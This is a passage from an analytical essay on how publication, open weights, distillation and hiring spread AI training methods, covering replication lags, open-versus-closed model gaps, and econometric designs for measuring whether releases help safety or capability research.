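Shared progress covers everything that reaches developers at about the same time, including methods that spread through hiring or that several companies discover independently. Methods can also leak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if companies agreed to hold back their most capable training runs, methods they discovered in the meantime could be leaked or stolen and speed up others. None of these routes requires publication, so publication could account for much less progress than the shared total.

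It could also be larger, because published research affects the other parts of the split too. Scaling laws, the clearest case, let a company predict from small training runs how good a much larger model will be, which makes spending heavily on chips less risky. If published scaling laws persuaded companies to buy those chips sooner, the regression would attribute the resulting progress to computing power. It is unclear how much publication would have sped up these purchases, since a company with enough chips could have fitted such curves itself.

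Mertens and colleagues also count the use of open weights as computing power. Many models in the sample are adapted from someone else's, and the researchers gave each of these the training data of the original model. A start-up that downloads one of Meta's models and spends a few hundred dollars adapting it therefore appears to have had Meta's computing budget. This does not affect the comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, which were both trained from scratch, but it hides much of what followers gained from openness.

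Private progress can also come from published ideas, if one company uses them before the others. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of comments, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, with the first reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. On this reading, both companies benefited from the same advance about a year apart. The advance would appear as OpenAI's private advantage in a regression on data ending in March 2025, but might appear as shared if the data ended in 2027. We cannot tell from the timing alone whether Anthropic learned the method from publications, hired people who knew it or worked it out alone. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code.

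The share of progress attributed to shared knowledge reveals little about how much publication contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 7.5-fold gain, in logarithmic terms, came from publications and half from people changing jobs. Publication would then have contributed a factor of √7.5, or about 2.7. If published scaling laws also led companies to use ten times as much computing power as they otherwise would have, publication's total contribution would be a factor of about 27. But if rivals would have rediscovered every method before the period ended, and bought the same chips anyway, publication would have added nothing by that date. The regression is consistent with all these cases because it doesn't estimate the rediscovery lag.

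### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

There is much less evidence about the frontier since 2025, when the leading developers were disclosing little about their methods. The best new data come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), even though he acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

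Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of −ln 0.40 = 0.92. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

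METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on unseen code from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers loss by less than the one before, so a steady build-up of chips should have slowed the decline.

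However, the "seven times faster" figure is partly due to how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this is right, many of the methods behind the sudden drop in loss predate it, and some may already have been public.

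The drop could also be partly due to the test. Mowshowitz mentions concerns that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between models and that the test set was small. Newer models may also train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this with 19 open-weight models and found that scores on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, and that the choice of text hardly affected the results. This makes the test's use of code a less likely explanation for the acceleration, though OpenAI's training data may differ from that of the open models.

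### How much of the recent gain is unpublished

OpenAI has kept its training methods largely secret since GPT-4, so anything new it discovered for the 2026 models is probably private, unless others have found and published it too. Private methods can probably make training much more efficient. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports that its own training method is more than ten times as efficient as those used for the leading open-weight models. Magic says it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $500,000. If a company without a giant stock of chips can gain that much privately, OpenAI could have too.

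The loss record cannot settle this, because OpenAI's chart does not show how much computing power each model took. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the calculation such data would allow. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates from its scaling curve that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model. Effective compute has then grown tenfold, with a factor of 3 from more computation and about 3.3 from better methods. Some of the 3.3 may depend on the extra computation, since many methods work better at larger scale. Davidson therefore recommends also training a model with the new methods and the old amount of computation.

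Comparing the new model with the best published recipe of 2026 would separate the contribution of published methods from that of private ones. If that recipe would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the new model, published methods would account for a factor of 2 and the company's own methods for a factor of about 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, chips would have supplied 48 percent of the gain, published methods 30 percent and private methods 22 percent. Only the company can make this comparison for its own frontier models, and a published recipe may contain ideas that the company would have found anyway.

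Even a complete account of how much pretraining progress rested on shared knowledge would cover only part of recent progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, newer ones scored higher on Epoch AI's index by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall. If the same is true of OpenAI's models, around half of their recent improvement could come from methods that do not show up in the loss record, and nobody outside the company can say how many of those methods are published.

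## How quickly rivals reproduce a frontier result

Dividing past progress into shared and private parts does not show how long the rediscovery lag is. The replication lag, the time a rival takes to match a frontier result, is more informative if researchers can work out how much publication shortened it.

### What an imitator needs

To copy a new kind of language model, a company has to know that it can be built, so that it can decide where to focus its effort. It needs the method and the settings, such as how much each training step should change the weights. It also needs training data, code that works across many chips, people who have done similar work, and enough computing power.

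Publication can supply everything on this list except the people and the computing power. A paper usually gives the method and some of the settings. A product launch without a paper still shows that the result is achievable. Released weights let a recipient skip nearly all the other steps if it only wants to use or adapt the model, but they contain no instructions for building a better one. Few developers release everything that publication can supply. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) came with a full account of the training data.

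### Copying GPT-3

In 2022 Ben Cottier studied nine models, most of them similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, and estimated how much publication had helped their developers. OpenAI had published GPT-3's method and settings but not its training code or data. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time contributors, released the smaller GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, and Meta released OPT-175B, which was the same size as GPT-3, that May.

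| What the imitators had or lacked | Cottier's best guess | His 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Published settings | Saved 8 percent of the computing cost of a copy, or about $440,000 | 1 to 20 percent |
| Published settings | Saved EleutherAI two weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Unpublished training code | Would have saved EleutherAI two months | 1 to 6 months |
| Unpublished training code | Would have saved Meta two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
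| Unpublished data and the code to process it | Would have saved EleutherAI four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These are one analyst's judgements, not measurements. To get the 8 percent, Cottier started from a personal guess that finding good settings takes 35 percent of a project's computation. A researcher who had trained large models suggested about 10 percent. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times the weight, which produces (3 × 10 + 35) ÷ 4, or about 16 percent, and then halved the result because imitators could have started from the published settings of other models.

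The difference between EleutherAI and Meta is more convincing than either number. Meta's engineers could write the code themselves, so having it would have saved them less time. Shevlane and Dafoe expected this pattern.

Cottier thought the late release of weights had helped the leading developers little. When Meta released OPT-175B, about two years after GPT-3, Google and DeepMind had already built better models. Cottier estimated that OPT-175B and BLOOM, another open model, would speed up progress on particular applications by about half a month (range zero to two months) and would hardly affect the general abilities that come from larger training runs. Releasing the weights of a frontier model, or giving weights to researchers who have no model of their own, could have a much larger effect.

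Cottier also forecast, with 70 percent confidence, that the three leading developers would be more closed on average in each later year than in 2022. This has broadly come true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now disclose little about their largest models, although OpenAI and Google have released the weights of weaker ones. Cottier was equally confident that at least one developer would stay within a year of the frontier and deliberately spread its results. That also happened, although Cottier had suggested Meta for this role, which Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have since largely taken over.

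Cottier expected the leaders to stay more than two years ahead of everyone else, but their lead shrank to months while they were disclosing less. This shows that rivals can catch up quickly with developers that keep their methods secret. It doesn't prove that disclosure had stopped mattering, because the followers could learn from one another's open work and had far more money than EleutherAI.

### What OpenAI's o1 gave away

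The best-known recent case is DeepSeek's reproduction of OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. OpenAI showed o1 on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but not how. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores, together with its weights and a description of its training. R1 came 130 days after o1, the same lag that Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, perhaps a tenth as many as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

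If DeepSeek could match o1 in 130 days without OpenAI's method, then publishing the method could have brought R1's release forward by at most 130 days. The saving would have been smaller because DeepSeek would still have had to train and test a model. If that took three months, the length of training run that Epoch AI uses as an illustration, publication would have saved about 40 days.

The rediscovery lag for the idea itself could have been much longer than 130 days, because o1 had already shown every rival that reasoning models worked, and OpenAI had named the general approach. Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. The 130 days also leave out the time between OpenAI finishing o1 and announcing it. Some rivals may already have been close, though. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had a reasoning model working about two weeks after the announcement,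 which would have been hard to do without earlier work.

A developer that keeps its method secret can still reveal something valuable to rivals by selling the product. Keeping the product secret too would slow rivals more, but few companies can afford to do that for long. R1 did not bring DeepSeek level with OpenAI, which had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1's release.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives some idea of how much unpublished details matter. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but described the design only in outline. A small academic team used that outline to build its own program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The two teams published their papers on the same day in July 2021, so the academics had worked without DeepMind's full design or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure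 of accuracy, against 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. The missing details may not account for the whole difference, because RoseTTAFold also used about half as much computation.

### How far behind open models are

A single case cannot show how long imitation usually takes, so analysts take the best open-weight model's score on a test and find when a closed model first reached that score.

Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. Raschka uses a similar index, introduced in October by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of task a model can finish about half the time. Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a specialised Epoch AI index, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from the British government's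 AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Estimate | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
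| Raschka, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because analysts measure it on different dates. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and none had. An average over several months, like Epoch AI's, therefore isn't directly comparable with a figure for one date.

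The choice of test makes an even larger difference. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, 71 days behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, treats the same model as the first open one to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then about 16 months old. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short hacking tasks, but on long attacks against simulated networks it matched only a model nearly seven months old. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes open models as always 6 to 18 months behind.

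Trend lines have predicted the gap poorly. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended one such line and predicted a gap of zero on 3 December, but Raschka calculated a gap of 93 days for that date. Dborin's average across 18 tests, which had stayed just under five months, was closer to Raschka's figure.

Public tests probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or the questions can end up in its training data. Both are less likely when testers keep the questions private. A comparison covering 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. When Artificial Analysis revised its main index so that 60 percent of it used private questions or hidden answers, the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3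 points to 12.

Privacy is unlikely to explain all of that increase. The gap was widest on a set of difficult exam questions and a set of scientific research tasks, and Artificial Analysis describes neither as private. Open models may do worse on harder or less familiar work. The private tests may also put them at a slight disadvantage, because testers often run open Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions from the developer, and those servers sometimes run a model badly.

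Keeping a model's weights secret, or even limiting who can use it, does not necessarily lengthen the lag. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders, because the model could build complete cyberattacks without help. Five months later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that an open model from Z.ai had strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their timing fits Barry's estimate, which is based on the same model.

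### Why the gap does not measure publication alone

A method that everyone can use does not necessarily help followers catch up, so a short lag does not by itself show that knowledge spreads freely. Epoch AI explains that if a leader has ten times as much computing power as a follower, and a published method doubles what both get out of it, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

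Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write this as a formula. Suppose that both developers start with effective compute C₀, and that better chips and shared methods multiply it by g each year. The leader also multiplies its own spending on computation by i each year. After t years,

leader ÷ follower = (i × g)ᵗC₀ ÷ gᵗC₀ = iᵗ

Shared progress, g, cancels out. The gap in test scores can still close, because most tests have a maximum score. If a follower's error rate falls from 20 percent to 2 percent while a leader's falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1, although the leader still makes half as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always disappears in the long run on a measure with an upper limit. It persists on most measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete.

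A lag in months avoids the problem of maximum scores, but it can shrink even when the follower has not caught up in relative terms. If effective compute grows by a factor G a year for both developers, and the leader has R times as much as the follower, the follower is ln R ÷ ln G years behind. With a tenfold difference and fivefold annual growth, that is about 17 months. If published methods then make everyone's training three times as efficient each year, G rises to 15 and the lag falls to about 10 months, although the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

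The actual lag is shorter than this arithmetic suggests, so followers probably have some advantage that leaders lack. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. If shared methods were improving threefold a year, they would account for a factor of about 1.7 over that period, leaving a factor of nearly 7 unexplained. Some of that may be error, since Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and some may come from Moonshot's own research or from tuning to public tests.

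Distillation could explain much of the rest. Developers use the word loosely to mean training a model on another model's answers. This requires only access to the product, so a rival can do it even if nothing is published. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to pass R1's skills on to smaller models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, and one of them, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens.

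Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold difference in computing power severalfold without closing it. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, and a leader can reserve its best models for itself or for chosen customers.

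Hiring also spreads knowledge without publication, both to and from the leading companies. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while leading American companies pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. The supply of chips depends on export controls, smuggling and cloud rental. Closed developers may gain another advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests, and a rival could not gain those users by reading published research.

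The open-closed gap also depends on which developers choose to release weights. In April 2026, Meta offered Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, only as a closed model. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same month, scored 152. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, as it used to do with its Llama models, the best open model would have scored three points higher without anyone having learned a new method.

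### AI agents and the rediscovery lag

AI agents that write code and run experiments can do some of the work that publication used to save rivals, so a paper saves them less time. Suppose a rival that knows only that a method exists needs four months to work it out and write the code, then three months to train a model. A full publication would save it the four months. If agents cut those four months to one, the same publication would save only one month. Training would still take three months in either case, unless the rival also got more chips.

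Cottier's figures would change in the same way. The code that might have saved EleutherAI two months in 2022 would save only a few days for a group whose agents could write it in that time. More of what rivals gain from publication would then be the knowledge that something works, which companies also reveal whenever they launch a product.

Software security offers an early sign that agents can reconstruct what a publisher left out. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave an open model the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what flaws the fixes addressed and how to exploit them. Rediscovering a training method is harder, because a fix shows which lines of code changed and an attack either works or doesn't, whereas a researcher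 may need a large and expensive training run to find out whether a method works at scale. Agents are also still unreliable at research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The conclusion was that AI could not yet do the organisation's job.

Followers may not get closer to the frontier even if they rediscover results sooner. Leading companies have the best agents and the most chips to run them on, so they may produce new results faster than others can rediscover the old ones. Epoch AI expects this could widen the capability gap even if the difference in computing power stays the same. If progress speeds up, a four-month lag would also leave followers further behind than it does today.

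University safety researchers have fewer chips for experiments than rival companies do, so agents could also widen the gap in how long the two groups take to rediscover a result. Withholding a result would then put the safety researchers even further behind the companies than it does now.

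## Comparing research before and after a release

When a developer releases a model's weights, researchers can compare outsiders' work in the weeks before and after the release. This comparison is less reliable than one based on a change in patent law, because the developer picks the date and may pick one when interest is already high. But outsiders seldom know the date far ahead, so a sudden change in their work soon after the release is some evidence that the release caused it.

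### GitHub activity after LLaMA

Habibi used this approach to study Meta's release of its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023. The study tracked about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, for 21 weeks around the release. About 4,800 other programmers served as the comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate.

The language-model researchers' activity dipped in the first week and then rose by 40 to 140 percent, depending on the estimation method. Public code contributions clearly rose only among academics. The estimate for industry researchers was also positive but could be due to chance. Companies keep most of their code private, so they may still have used LLaMA heavily. Academics probably had the most to gain, though, because few universities could have trained such a model themselves.

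Language-model research was already growing before the release, so continued growth could be mistaken for an effect of the release. If the researchers' activity had been rising 2 percent a week faster than other programmers', the average week in the second half of the study would be just over 20 percent busier than in the first half, even if LLaMA had changed nothing. That trend could explain a good part of a 40 percent rise, but only a much steeper one could explain a rise of 140 percent.

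OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, only 18 days after LLaMA's release, and GPT-4 also gave language-model researchers many new things to work on. Using only data from the weeks before GPT-4, Habibi still found a rise of 34 or 62 percent, depending on the method. GPT-4 therefore can't explain all of the increase, although this check uses less than three weeks of data after LLaMA's release. It also doesn't account for ChatGPT, which came out three months before LLaMA and drew people into the field throughout the study period.

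The choice of researchers might also inflate the result. The papers in Habibi's data run to January 2024, almost a year after LLaMA's release. If the sample includes people who started working on language models in the spring of 2023 and published that autumn, their activity would have risen that spring, possibly for reasons unrelated to LLaMA. A safer sample would contain only people who had published on language models before February 2023.

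A later interruption in access to an Anthropic model suggests that even a real increase in code activity may not mean much progress. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable the model for all customers to comply. Access returned 19 days later. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used the older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher on a well-known coding test. Yet when developers had access to it, the share of their proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent range from −1.4 to +4.3.

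The stronger model may have made little difference to everyday programming, or the measure may be too crude to detect one. Projects had accepted more than 90 percent of these developers' changes before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample of 2,019 changes, the author accepted their own change 95 percent of the time. A count of code contributions that barely changed when developers lost a better model is weak evidence about how much LLaMA advanced research.

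Another common measure is the fork, a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or alter it. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks of language-model projects around major American policy events, including restrictions on chip exports. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and by 0.012 per project associated with the United States, a difference of about one fork a week for every eight projects. Jin and colleagues describe this as an association. It fits the idea that people turn to open models when they fear losing access to closed ones, but fork counts measure interest, not whether anyone built something better.

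Habibi's study also doesn't separate safety research from capability research. A programmer who used LLaMA to examine how a model stores facts counts the same as one who used it to build a cheaper chatbot. *Position* (2025), which argues that frontier developers should have to release small versions of their models, does look at safety. It calls the LLaMA release a natural experiment and counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA's descendants for purposes such as finding ways to bypass a model's safeguards or preventing such bypasses. But it has no comparison group. Some of those researchers could have used OPT-175B or GPT-NeoX-20B, which were already available, and the paper doesn't count the capability studies that used LLaMA in the same period.

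### What investors and users did after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices react to a release within days, long before anyone can publish a paper that builds on it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares price changes around two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
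|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index of large American companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | No price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No price | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga explains that investors learned something about costs from R1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for an early version of o1, so investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed. Kimi K3 was priced much more like other frontier models. Investors learned from its release that there was one more good supplier, which was bad news mainly for Chinese companies selling similar products.

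These price changes don't isolate the effects of the releases. Companies were also reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these influences and considers the exact choice of dates somewhat arbitrary. R1 had been public for four days before prices moved much. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it had only promised to release the weights, so investors were reacting more to the product and its price than to anything outsiders could download.

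At best, share prices show who investors expected to gain or lose money, and investors can be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, which makes it unlikely that R1 had reduced the need for chips. A release could also transform safety research without affecting share prices, since hardly anyone makes money from safety research.

Taboga's usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. Total use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in the week after Kimi K3's. Over the same period, the share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 to 23 percent, even though use of those models grew almost fortyfold. The share was still 62 percent a year after R1's release, and nearly all of the fall came in the following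 six months, so later models or prices probably contributed more to it than R1 did.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so their behavior is a poor guide to how other users behave. You also can't tell from usage figures what people do with a model, because a safety test, a chatbot and a fraud can each use a million tokens.

### A triple difference

A researcher could use a triple difference, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences, to find out whether a release helps safety or capabilities more. The economist Jonathan Gruber introduced the method in 1994 to study laws that required American health insurance to cover childbirth. He compared workers likely and unlikely to use this coverage, in states with and without such a law, before and after the law took effect.

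For AI, the three comparisons would be before and after a release, work exposed to the release and work not exposed to it, and safety and capability research. If g is the percentage growth in output after the release, the triple difference is

(g of exposed safety work − g of unexposed safety work) − (g of exposed capability work − g of unexposed capability work)

The table shows how this works with invented numbers of papers.

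| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, exposed | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| Safety, unexposed | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Capability, exposed | 1,000 | 1,450 | 45% |
| Capability, unexposed | 1,000 | 1,150 | 15% |

Exposed safety research grew by 20 percentage points more than unexposed safety research. For capability research, the difference was 30 points. The triple difference is therefore 20 − 30 = −10 percentage points, which means that capability research gained relative to safety research. Someone who looked only at safety research might have concluded from the 20-point difference that the release was good for safety.

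The researcher has to decide which work is exposed to the release before looking at the results. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a useful way to divide the work. Researchers usually need a model's weights to examine its internals or to adapt it freely by further training, but a closed model is often enough if they only write prompts and study the answers. After a release of weights, the exposed work could therefore be safety studies of a model's internals and capability research on new ways to adapt or shrink a model. The unexposed work could be prompt-based safety tests and capability research on prompting techniques.

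People can also prompt an open model, so the release may help the unexposed group slightly and make the effect look too small. Projects that switch from prompting to working with the weights make the effect look too large. If five of the 100 unexposed safety projects switch, exposed work rises by 5 percent and unexposed work falls by 5 percent, so the difference grows by 10 percentage points without any additional research.

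### When the result can be trusted

A triple difference can work even when exposed and unexposed work don't have parallel trends, which ordinary difference-in-differences requires. Olden and Møen show in *The Triple Difference Estimator* that subtracting one biased estimate from another gives the right answer if the bias is the same in both. Suppose work with model weights was already growing 5 points a year faster than work with prompts in both fields. The estimates of 20 and 30 points would each be 5 points too high, but the difference between them would still be −10.

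The method fails if something other than the release affects one field's exposed work more than the other's. For example, a new type of chip might have made it cheaper to adapt models and added 12 points to the growth of exposed capability work alone. The release would then have raised that work by only 18 points, and the correct answer would be 20 − 18 = +2, a small relative gain for safety.

The direction of the result can also depend on whether growth is compared by subtracting percentages or by dividing. In the example, dividing gives (1.30 ÷ 1.10) ÷ (1.45 ÷ 1.15) = 0.94, so both methods favour capabilities. But if capability output had grown by 60 percent where exposed and 38 percent where not, subtraction would give 20 − 22 = −2 points, which favours capabilities, and division would give a ratio of 1.02, which favours safety. A study should report both and treat a result whose direction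 depends on the method as close to zero.

In many triple-difference studies, economists assume that the policy doesn't affect one of the groups. That assumption would be wrong here, because a release helps both safety and capability researchers. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Caron, 2025) shows that the calculation can still measure the difference between the two effects, but doesn't explain it. Capability research might gain more because of the kind of work it is, or because the people who do it have more chips. The simple difference is enough for deciding whether to release a similar model to the same community, but it would be a poor guide to what would happen if governments first gave safety researchers more chips.

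Caron also warns about policies that cause people to change groups. If LLaMA's release led some capability researchers to take up safety, their later papers could be classified by subject or by the researchers' previous field. Classifying by subject is better for measuring the effect on safety research, since it shouldn't matter who does the work.

A search in December 2026 found no study that had applied a triple difference to safety and capability research around an AI release. The online essay *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* proposes a simpler test. If safety research depends on frontier models, contributions should cluster soon after new models appear. If it doesn't, the delays between new models and contributions should be long and irregular, and many important findings should come from old or open models. The results would give some evidence about how safety researchers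 work, but without unexposed work or capability research for comparison, they couldn't show which field a release had helped more.

### Which events could be used

Several releases and closures might serve as the event in such a study, and none of them is ideal.

| Event | Timing | Possible comparison | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | Clear dates between February and November | Work that needed the larger versions, against work that the smallest could support | Others were building similar models |
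| LLaMA, February 2023 | Clear date, though a leak soon widened access | Work with weights, against work with prompts | ChatGPT's growth, and GPT-4 after 18 days |
| GPT-4's undisclosed methods, March 2023 | Clear date | No convincing one | The launch of GPT-4 itself |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Clear date | Work that needed R1's weights or its visible reasoning, against other work on reasoning models | OpenAI's o3-mini after 11 days |
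| Company embargoes | Outsiders rarely know the dates | Papers from companies without an embargo | Researchers moving to products |

GPT-2's staged release in 2019 allows the cleanest before-and-after comparison. OpenAI had already explained how the model worked and then released increasingly large versions, so each step changed little except the size of the model that outsiders could download. However, far fewer people worked on language-model safety then than now, and GPT-2 was so weak by today's standards that the results might not apply to current models.

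GPT-4 is the least useful of the five cases for this comparison. OpenAI withheld its methods on the same day that it offered the model to customers, which gave everyone new things to study, so comparing research before and after the release cannot separate the two effects. To measure how much secrecy held back research, a researcher would have to know which projects the missing details would have helped, and only people who have seen those details could judge that.

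R1 looks like a better release to study than LLaMA. More people were working on safety by 2025, and R1 divided exposed from unexposed work more sharply because it displayed its full reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 did not. Safety researchers who wanted to check whether a model's stated reasoning matches its behaviour now had a strong model to study, and capability researchers could train smaller models on R1's reasoning. But DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method together, so the study could measure only their combined effect. o3-mini may also have drawn people towards reasoning models in general. That would not bias the comparison if it affected exposed and unexposed work equally, or if any imbalance was the same in safety and capability research.

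Finding enough safety papers would be difficult for any of these events. Even if the eight counts in the invented example varied only by chance, the 95 percent range around the ratio of 0.94 would run from about 0.63 to 1.39, which is compatible with a large relative gain for either field. Narrowing the range enough to rule out a ratio of 1 would take nearly 40 times as many papers in every row, or about 4,000 exposed safety papers before the release alone. Strauss and colleagues found only 1,178 safety papers from eleven leading institutions in more than five years. A study of papers could therefore detect only a much larger effect than the one in the example. Code contributions are more plentiful, but it is again unclear what they measure.

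Combining several releases would provide more data but needs care. Economists often pool everyone a policy has not yet reached into one comparison group. In *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025) show that this can bias a triple difference when events happen at different times, because the mix of people in the group changes from one event to the next. They re-examined the effect of carbon trading in China on the share of patents for low-carbon technology. With the usual method, they found a statistically significant effect, but with their own method they found a smaller one that could be due to chance.

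Embargoes are hard for outsiders to study because they don't know which papers a company is holding back. The company knows, so it could run a much better experiment than any of these events provide. It could take papers it was willing to publish after either three or six months, choose the delay for each at random, then count the safety and capability papers that built on each group. Random assignment would make the two groups alike on average, so the company wouldn't need to assume anything about trends. The experiment would cover only papers that the company was prepared to release within six months, which probably excludes the ones its rivals would most like to read.

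## What safety research gains from openness

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from looking at what safety researchers use and whether they could have got it if nobody had published it.

### What different safety projects need

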